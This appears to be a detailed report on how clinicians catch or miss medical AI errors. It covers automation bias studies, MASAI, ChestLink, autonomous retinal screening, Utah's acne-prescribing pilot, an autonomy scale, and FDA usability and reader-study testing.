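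Explanations from an AI can make clinicians slightly more accurate. In a study of 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, accuracy was 79.9% using AI without explanations and 82.7% with them, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*).

 Xu and colleagues' physicians gained most from a bare prediction and least from a language model's explanation, but that difference could easily be chance.

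Researchers have seldom measured how AI explanations affect safety, the outcome that matters most here. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, and explanations improved it in 24 of them. Only six studies measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the others found mixed results or no effect. More trust is an improvement only if the AI's output is reliable, so a manufacturer should not offer higher trust ratings as evidence that doctors will catch errors.

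### Confidence displays and withheld advice

In the knee study, displaying the AI's confidence did not work well as a cue for doctors to look harder. The display was a coloured bar, and the researchers warned clinicians beforehand not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. The AI still misled them most often when the bar showed only 25% confidence, and over much of the low-confidence range they were less accurate with the AI than without it.

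A stronger signal worked better in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

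The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which one helped. The use of planted errors probably also made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models can readily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the light would be green for a wrong answer.

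Wang and colleagues propose going further and hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it is more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 knee scans would cut misleading events by 41.7% and lose only 3.2% of the helpful corrections. Total mistakes would fall by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. They simulated this by replacing the assisted readings of those scans with the same clinicians' unaided ones. Because they chose the 16 scans using the same data on which they measured the benefit, the effect would probably be smaller on new scans.

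Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a related approach in which a second model identifies the predictions to withhold (*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*). With either method, the screen has to make clear when the AI has given no opinion.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Doctors who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's suggestion either before or after making a first diagnosis. When the suggestion came with a language model's explanation, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw it before making a diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department at Columbia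 (DBMI), presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

However, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. In the trial described in *AI as teammate in medical diagnosis*, physicians scored slightly higher when the AI's advice came first, though that difference could also be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Judging first may therefore make doctors less likely to over-rely on the AI but more likely to wrongly reject its advice.

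Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice does not fully prevent over-reliance. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, but when the model contradicted a correct answer, they still abandoned their answer about a third of the time.

Forced justification requires doctors to give a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Chanda and colleagues' study included a similar step, in which doctors had to judge every cited source before giving a final answer. Because all the doctors had to do this, the study cannot show whether it helped. A manufacturer that lists forced justification as a risk control would need to compare doctors who have to give reasons with doctors who do not, and count both the wrong advice they accept and the correct advice they reject.

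## Choosing how the clinician and the AI share the decision

A manufacturer can decide when the clinician sees the AI's output and whether the clinician sees every case. It states that decision in the intended purpose, which determines what the manufacturer must prove about the device. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy but does not specify which arrangement suits which use. Six arrangements are common or plausible in clinical work.

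| Arrangement | What the clinician can still catch | Clinician's workload | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown after the clinician's own reading | Any error visible in the case | A full reading plus a second look | Token first readings; correct advice dismissed |
| AI shown at once | Any visible error, if the clinician looks beyond the output | Often less than a full reading | The clinician looks only where the AI points |
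| AI reorders the queue | Everything, but sometimes late | Unchanged | An urgent case that the AI misses waits longer |
| AI as one of two readers | Disease that the AI overlooked | About half that of two human readers | Both readers miss the same cases |
| AI clears normal cases | Nothing in the cleared cases | Falls by the share cleared | A sick patient receives a normal report |
| AI acts alone within limits | Only what comes back through referrals, complaints or audits | Lowest | The same error affects many patients before anyone notices |

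Hospitals can change from one arrangement to another without meaning to. If radiologists save time by looking at a second-opinion program's boxes before reading the image themselves, they are using the program in a way that the manufacturer may never have tested.

### Before or after the clinician's own reading

Showing the AI's output only after clinicians record their own opinion saves no reading time, but it lets the hospital check later whether a clinician missed something by relying too much on the AI or would have missed it anyway. Showing the output from the start is faster. Clinicians in the knee-scan study took about a third less time per scan when they had the AI's diagnosis. But the hospital then has no unaided opinion to compare with the final one.

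Experiments have not found a clear difference in final accuracy between the two orders, so legal risk may influence the choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study of how members of the public judge malpractice cases. About 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% against one who had also read it beforehand. These figures measure blame, not safety, but they suggest that a manufacturer that designs for speed may leave the radiologists who use its product more exposed in court.

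### Reordering the queue

Some software moves suspected emergencies to the front of the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan, so no diagnosis depends on the AI alone.

The risk is that the software delays patients whose condition it misses. Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes per head scan. If the software overlooks a bleed on one scan and moves eight others ahead of it, that patient waits 40 minutes longer than without the software. The average wait for flagged patients could still be short, so a manufacturer should also report how long patients wait when the software misses their condition. Radiologists may also come to treat unflagged scans as safe and read them less carefully.

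### Two readers and the MASAI trial

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

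Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

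| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses of the same trial found 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Dropping the second radiologist would cut the reading work by about 50%, so the AI arrangement achieved most of that reduction.

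The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it met that standard by a small margin. The trial does not establish the 12% reduction that both AusDoc and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) present as its result. Its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

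The gain in sensitivity is better supported. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so it is less likely to have come from finding growths that would never have caused harm.

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, which is the trial's important feature for human oversight. When the program gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. That radiologist could become careless after learning that low scores nearly always mean healthy breasts. The trial recruited women for about 20 months, far longer than the laboratory experiments on automation bias, and any carelessness that developed did not cancel out the benefits. But the trial compared the two arrangements as a whole, so its results do not show how carefully radiologists read the low-scoring images.

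Using the AI as one of the two readers goes further, because no mammogram is then read by two radiologists by default. A third person has to settle disagreements, and if that person habitually sides with the radiologist, the cancers that only the AI found will be missed. The arrangement also depends on the two readers making different mistakes, and in the Japanese X-ray test the doctors also missed most of the cancers that the program missed.

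### Clearing normal cases

Some software does part of the work without a clinician. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on archived X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), whereas radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. Part of the gap may come from radiologists leaving out minor findings that did not matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

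The software achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal images, which would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reading. It also cleared ten abnormal images, one of which showed a critical finding, so about one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. That share would be much smaller in a healthier population, because most of these patients had something abnormal on their X-ray.

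Radiologists cannot catch any of these errors at the time because they do not see the images. The hospital has to look for the errors afterwards, for instance by having a radiologist read a sample of the cleared images.

### Devices that act alone within limits

The best-known autonomous device in the US checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as IDx-DR, through the De Novo route, and its maker later renamed it LumineticsCore. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people in primary care. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest.

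The eye specialist sees only the patients whom the device refers, and so can correct its false alarms but not its misses. About one in eight patients with the disease would go home without a referral. The yearly test gives them another chance of detection, and many of them would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The limits on the device also replace much of the supervision that a clinician would otherwise provide. It tests for one disease in a defined group of patients and rejects photographs that are too poor to analyse.

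### Utah's acne pilot

A company can also start with full human approval and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Derm, an app that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Its maker, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in October 2026.

The legal basis is a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily relaxes a state rule for one company. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that the arrangement is not an endorsement and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

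A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the "hard stops" at which the app must block a case or pass it to a physician, including severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and age under 18. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports how the company says review will loosen.

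| Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None announced |

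The state office and the company both describe the last sample as monthly, though some reports, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), describe it as weekly. Moving to a lighter form of review requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state office adds that the app must not have missed a hard stop.

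These targets are reasonable, but 100 patients are too few to give the state precise estimates. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients suffered a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that the app prescribes well, because a physician who sees the app's choice before making their own may agree with it out of automation bias. Nolla's figure of more than 96% agreement in earlier cases, reported in ASCO AI in Oncology, has the same weakness. The evidence for ending advance approval would be better if physicians chose a treatment from the scan and questionnaire before seeing the app's choice. The state would also need to know what the disagreements were about, since mistaking another skin disease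 for acne matters much more than preferring a different cream.

Even a careful physician who works only from the app's file cannot catch every error. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, neither the app nor the physician will know. To find such errors, the company would have to contact patients afterwards or examine some of them in person.

Later review can stop a course of treatment, but only after the patient has been on it for a few days. That is tolerable for an acne cream, since a patient given the wrong one can usually just stop using it. A week's delay in review would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

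The move to sampling needs evidence about rare errors, because a sample can easily miss them. If 500 cases passed with no serious event, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. If the app then made the same mistake with ten patients in a month, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. The review of every side effect and escalation catches some of the mistakes that sampling misses, but only those that somebody notices.

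Utah has already tightened one such threshold. In a separate pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. It could originally move beyond advance approval after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medications. The change makes sense because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the AI will perform with antidepressants. In November, a year after the pilot began, Tanner (2026) found in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every renewal.

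Any loosening of physician review also has to be reversible. After a severe adverse event in the acne pilot, the regulators must be notified within 24 hours, and physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription. The company therefore needs enough physicians on call to resume full review at short notice, even when they normally check only one case in ten.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review, since a state can waive only its own rules. The federal exemption for decision support would probably not apply to Nolla once the app prescribes directly, because it covers software that advises a health professional.

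### The autonomy gradient

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for describing how the clinician and the AI share a decision.

| Level | Name | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A search tool that finds the relevant guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A program that draws boxes on a chest X-ray |
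| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | An acne prescription that waits for a physician's approval |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | An acne prescription that the app issues itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | A system that manages a patient's diabetes for months and revises its own plan |

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the AI begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, such as a finished order, and a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for each case before the system releases the action. At A3, the system begins to act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time.

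Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action in a particular workflow, rather than to the whole product. This is useful because one product can work at several levels. Queue-sorting software arguably works at A3 when it moves a scan, since nobody approves the move, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Likewise, the AI in MASAI decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram but only advised them on whether it showed cancer.

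They also propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice", modelled on the rules that define what a nurse or physician may do, would record what the system may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would connect that authority to evidence from where the system is used and to the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would withhold the action, lower the system's level of autonomy or suspend the system.

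The scale is less informative about what happens after an action. In the acne pilot, replacing advance approval with later review moves the system from A2 to A3. Reducing that review from every case to a tenth of them appears to keep the system at A3, although it removes most of the remaining human checks. Liu and Liu present the scale as a proposal that still needs independent testing, including tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

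### Autonomous software or a hurried reviewer

Suppose a hospital can either let a well-tested AI system act alone or give a clinician ten seconds to approve each output. Many people would assume that adding the clinician makes the system safer.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A hurried clinician may catch few of the AI's errors and overrule some of its correct outputs. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did this and were less accurate than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The illusion can also weaken the evidence that a device is safe, because the maker of an advisory device can assume that a clinician will make up for its errors, whereas the maker of an autonomous one has to show that it is safe by itself.

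Autonomous AI can also provide care to patients who would otherwise wait or go without. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from an advocacy group, would license autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider. Operators would need malpractice insurance and patients' informed consent, and patients would keep a right to human review.

Opponents think supporters underestimate how much judgment routine care involves. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that renewing a prescription often means asking whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue and whether a new drug interacts with the old one. Utah's medical licensing board made a similar argument in April 2026, when it recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot.

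The early results do not settle the dispute. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

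A reviewer with ten seconds may also catch mistakes that a test on clean data never includes, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name. Software can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients, while a tired doctor's mistakes are usually more scattered. The term "well-tested" is also vague. At a conference that Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said that nobody knows.

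The case for autonomy is strongest when the task is narrow, the harm is reversible and someone will later find the cases the AI missed. Retinal screening and acne creams come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A sepsis alert does not, because a missed case can kill within hours. A hospital can also save time without making the AI autonomous. In MASAI's AI-supported screening, a radiologist read every image and a second radiologist read only those with the highest risk. The hospital could then give clinicians more time for difficult cases.

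Utah may force hospitals to face this choice. A draft law that the state published on 24 November 2026 would define meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient, before it reaches that patient and with authority to change it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

- spot checks on some of the outputs
- checking after the output has reached the patient
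- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, without judging the output itself
- a mere right to veto an output that otherwise takes effect by default
- review by someone whose caseload, time or information does not allow them to judge each output properly

The acne pilot would no longer meet this definition once it moved beyond advance approval. The draft would still permit it, because systems that act without prior review could operate under a regulatory mitigation agreement. The last item on the list would apply much more widely, including in ordinary hospitals. If a department gave its radiologists ten seconds per image, their signatures would not count as meaningful review, and the state could argue that the department was running an autonomous system without permission. The department might reply that a signature is the "affirmative decision" that the draft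 requires for an assistive system. The draft sets no maximum number of outputs or minimum review time, so the outcome would probably depend on evidence of what the radiologists caught.

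## Testing whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Manufacturers can run two kinds of test before sale to check whether clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes. In usability validation, which the FDA calls human factors validation, representative users do realistic tasks with the finished product while observers record problems. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI, and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. Usability validation is better for learning why users make errors, and a reader study is better for measuring how often they do. EU law leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify its tests, so the more detailed official advice comes from the US.

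### Usability validation

The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, a table of the tasks users perform, the errors they could make and the harm that could follow. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, defines a task as critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. For a chest X-ray program, looking for nodules on an image that the program hasn't marked with boxes is surely a critical task.

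The manufacturer also records in the table how it will check that each risk control works. In a simulated-use test, a radiologist might read a worklist that includes cancers the program missed. In a knowledge task, the radiologist might answer a question such as "Does an image without boxes mean the lungs are clear?" Nearly every radiologist would answer no, but some might still stop looking at unmarked images. The clinicians in the knee-scan study all denied that the AI had misled them, so a manufacturer should not use knowledge tasks alone to test for automation bias.

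Simulated use is more informative, but a small test gives only a rough idea of how often errors occur. If 15 radiologists each review an image containing a cancer that the program missed, and all 15 find it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. But a small test can show the manufacturer what to change, for example if three of the radiologists overlook the cancer and explain that they took a green banner for an all-clear.

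FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) says that users may be unable to "easily and independently verify" what a complex model recommends, so they are prone to misinterpret its output. The FDA expects interpretation to be harder for users with little training in reading such output, in urgent situations, and when updates change the model. It recommends that any usability evaluation show that users can find important information and apply it in real clinical decisions. For more complex devices, the manufacturer could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next.

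### Which test results the FDA asks for

Separate FDA guidance, finalized in May 2026 and in use since 1 August, covers how much usability evidence a manufacturer should submit and sets out three categories.

| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manufacturer changes a device but not its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary |
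| 2 | The device has no critical tasks, the change does not affect them, or there are good reasons not to submit new test data | A written rationale |
| 3 | The device has critical tasks and existing evidence is not enough | A full report with validation test results |

A new chest X-ray program has critical tasks, so it falls into category 2 or 3. Which one depends on the history of similar interfaces, the complexity of this one and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. The FDA describes complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring, maintenance and systems with many steps, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026). A screen that draws boxes is simple by that standard, even though it is difficult to decide whether to trust a screen with no boxes. A manufacturer could therefore argue for category 2 and submit no test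 of whether radiologists catch the program's misses.

The FDA could reply that validation is probably necessary for types of device with known use errors. But that reply depends on whether accepting a wrong output counts as a use error, which is disputed. Lenz also warns companies that FDA reviewers usually expect to see usability results, whatever category the company chose, and that inspectors may ask for them later.

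In a more troubling example the FDA gives for category 1, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, without altering the screen. Fiala and Maiorana's sample wording for the submission concludes that no further human factors data are necessary. But a better algorithm can change how doctors behave even if the screen looks the same. If the software used to miss one lesion in ten and now misses one in fifty, doctors will see its mistakes less often and may stop searching for themselves. The company would still have to show that the new algorithm works, but it could do that without observing any doctors.

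The FDA asks for more evidence when a change affects a critical task. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, the manufacturer can then replace new testing with a written rationale only if it has objective evidence that its risk controls still work. The same condition would make sense for a substantial change to an algorithm.

### Reader studies

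In its draft guidance on AI software, the FDA distinguishes the performance of the model alone from that of the "human-device team". The more a device acts by itself, the more its standalone performance matters. For AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images, reader studies are typically the main evidence, because they measure how much the tool helps its intended users. Some devices need evidence of both standalone and team performance.

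The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA put finishing it on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. Manufacturers can use the draft for planning, but it is not binding and the final version may differ.

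In a reader study, doctors can read each image alone and see the AI's output immediately afterwards, as in the Japanese X-ray test, or read with and without the AI in separate sessions, as in the knee-scan study. The first design is quicker to run, but it guarantees a careful first reading without the AI, which doctors in a clinic might skip. A manufacturer whose product shows the AI's output as soon as the image opens should therefore use separate sessions, because the first design would test a safer way of working than the one its product allows.

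The FDA also recommends precautions against results that overstate performance. The manufacturer should fix the study plan and the criteria for success in advance, keep the test cases away from the people who develop the model, and hide the correct diagnoses from the readers. It should also check whether the software's quality control discards difficult cases. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs for poor quality. That app may appear more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. In a reader study, the same filter would remove some of the AI errors on which readers most need to be tested.

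### How a device can pass while its safeguard fails

In the draft, the FDA suggests asking whether users with the device do at least as well as users alone. This comparison can reveal little about whether users catch the device's errors, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose a test includes 100 cancers. The AI finds 95 of them, and radiologists reading alone find 85. When radiologists use the AI, they confirm 98% of the cancers it finds, which is about 93. They also catch one of the five it misses, for a total of about 94. The device passes easily because 94 is more than 85.

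| Who reads the images | Cancers found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 85 |
| AI alone | 95 |
| Radiologists with AI, catching none of its 5 misses | 93 |
| Radiologists with AI, catching 1 of its 5 misses | 94 |
| Radiologists with AI, catching its misses at their unaided rate of 85% | 97 |

The device would have passed even if the radiologists had caught none of the cancers the AI missed. The improvement came almost entirely from the AI's own detections, so the test does not support a claim that radiologists make up for its errors. The radiologists and the AI together found slightly fewer cancers than the AI alone.

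If radiologists catch 85% of the misses rather than 20%, the total changes by only about three cancers, but the number of patients whose cancer goes undetected falls from about six in 100 to fewer than three.

The figure of 97 is probably too optimistic, because the cancers that an AI misses tend to be hard for people to find too, as they were in the Japanese test. A fair comparison would have the same radiologists read the same missed cancers without the AI. If they still found only one of the five, there would be no sign of over-reliance, but they would still be a weak safeguard.

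### Including enough AI errors

Five AI misses were too few for the manufacturer in this example to tell how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. The radiologists caught one of the five, a rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 72%, so they might catch almost none of the AI's misses or most of them.

With 100 AI misses, the same 20% catch rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The manufacturer would need 2,000 cancers to collect that many misses at their natural frequency. If five in every 1,000 X-rays showed cancer, radiologists would have to read 400,000 images.

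Enrichment, which means including more of the rare cases than clinicians would normally see, makes the test practical. The manufacturer could run the AI on 2,000 archived cancers and ask radiologists to read the 100 it missed, along with some it caught and some normal images. This uses the AI's own mistakes, so nobody has to invent plausible ones. A full test would also include false alarms, since radiologists can err by accepting a box the AI has drawn on healthy tissue.

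The margin of 8 points assumes 100 independent readings. If ten radiologists each read the same ten missed cancers, that also makes 100 readings, but a tumour that is invisible to one radiologist is probably invisible to the others. Statisticians therefore divide the number of readings by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *n* is the number of readings per case and *r* is how strongly those readings agree. With an *r* of 0.3, the 100 readings count as only about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 15 points. Differences in skill between radiologists would widen it further. The FDA draft also warns that failing to account for repeated observations can make confidence intervals too narrow.

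In this calculation, adding missed cancers helps more than adding radiologists. Doubling the number of missed cancers to 20 gives the equivalent of 54 independent readings, compared with 30 from doubling the number of radiologists to 20.

### How enrichment changes readers' behaviour

Like the trials with planted errors, an enriched test can make radiologists more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work. They may also search harder because so many of the images show cancer. Both effects would raise the catch rate, so a good result may not hold in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right. A poor result is more worrying, because radiologists missed the errors even under conditions that encouraged suspicion.

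The manufacturer can reduce this problem by spreading the AI's errors over more clinicians. For example, 50 radiologists could each read two images with cancers that the AI missed, 38 with cancers that it found, and several hundred normal images. Each radiologist would then see the AI miss 5% of cancers, as in practice, and the study would still produce 100 readings of AI misses. But recruiting 50 radiologists is expensive, and cancer would still be far more common in the study than in a clinic.

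The manufacturer could more cheaply measure the effect of enrichment by randomly assigning some radiologists to a set with many AI errors and others to a set with few, then comparing how they read the cancers the AI missed that appear in both sets. It could also check whether the catch rate rises during a session, which might mean radiologists are becoming suspicious.

Enrichment also distorts the overall accuracy, but the manufacturer can easily correct this by measuring the two rates separately and weighting them by how often the AI is right or wrong in practice. In the example, that gives (95% × 98%) + (5% × 20%), or about 94%.

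### What a reviewer should look for

A notified body, an FDA reviewer or a hospital buying the software could ask for four results beyond overall accuracy.

- **The catch rate on wrong outputs.** This should come with a confidence interval, the number of AI errors in the test, and separate figures for missed disease and false alarms. The natural pass mark is the rate that the manufacturer assumed in its risk file. If the file assumes that radiologists catch nine out of ten misses, a test result of 20% means that the risk estimate is wrong.
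- **Correct judgements abandoned.** Suppose radiologists find 20 of 100 missed cancers when they use the AI. If they found 60 of the same cancers alone, they lost at least 40 correct findings. If they found only 20 alone, the AI may have done little harm. People also change their minds by chance, so some radiologists should read the cases twice without the AI for comparison.
- **Time spent.** The average for all images can hide a problem. A reviewer should ask how long radiologists spent on images where the AI marked nothing, and whether those who missed the cancer had looked for less time.
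- **Results by experience.** Since wrong advice tends to mislead inexperienced readers more often, a manufacturer that tested only senior specialists could report a far better result than a hospital with junior staff would get.

The FDA's draft already lists users' skill among the subgroups that a manufacturer should analyse where relevant. Most of the other figures need no extra readings, because a reader study with separate sessions records what each radiologist decided with and without the AI. The main extra work is collecting enough cases that the AI gets wrong.

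A low catch rate can also mean that the AI is better and misses only the hardest cancers. Reviewers should therefore compare the catch rate with how often the same radiologists detect cancer in the same cases without the AI, and should not rank products by catch rate alone.

### Seven human-factors risks

Automation bias is only one problem that a manufacturer might test for. Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues identify seven in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The guide is meant for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their products, and it draws on standards, regulatory guidance, research and discussions with experts. TU Dresden summarises it in *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

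Some of these risks appear within an hour of use, while others take years to develop, so a test before sale can cover only some of them.

| Risk in the guide | Example with a chest X-ray program | Could a short test before sale reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A doctor takes a box for a diagnosis of cancer | Yes |
| Miscalibrated trust | A radiologist accepts or dismisses nearly every box | Partly, since trust changes with experience |
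| Automation bias | A radiologist signs unmarked images without a proper look | Partly, if the test includes enough misses |
| Deskilling | Radiologists become worse at reading without the program | No |
| Technostress | Constant false alarms exhaust the staff | Only the early signs |
| Indication creep | A hospital starts using a program for adults on children | No |
| Errors after system changes or in different operating modes | A radiologist does not realise that an update has raised the threshold for drawing a box | Yes, if the test includes the change |

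The guide recommends that manufacturers define the users, the setting and the division of tasks between the person and the AI. It also recommends that they present results clearly, provide training and a safe fallback where necessary, tell users about changes to the system, and watch for over-reliance after sale. The researchers plan to try these recommendations on real devices, so there is no evidence yet that following them makes a product safer.

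*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), an industry position paper with authors from companies including Siemens, Philips and Stryker, goes through the usability standard IEC 62366-1 step by step and adds risks specific to AI.

British manufacturers may get official guidance too. In its September 2026 final report, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the MHRA advise manufacturers on including human factors when they develop, design and test AI devices, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomed the recommendation.

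### What the public evidence shows

Few AI devices have public evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients or users forward in time. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published research for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices out of 1,357 |
|---|---|
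| A registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Posted trial results | 12 (0.9%) |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
| A test of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital | 3 (0.2%) |

Manufacturers may have tested more than the three devices in these figures, because a reader study on archived images may not appear in a trial register, and a company may give results to the FDA without publishing them. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. A reader study with enough AI errors would be better evidence of whether clinicians catch mistakes than a large trial that reports only average outcomes. But doctors and hospitals cannot use unpublished results, and Lunde adds that other countries often treat FDA clearance as grounds for using a device.

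Recalls give some idea of what testing before sale misses. A study of 950 AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. However, recalls mainly reveal faults in the product. A program that works to specification may not be recalled even if radiologists overlook the kinds of findings it is known to miss.

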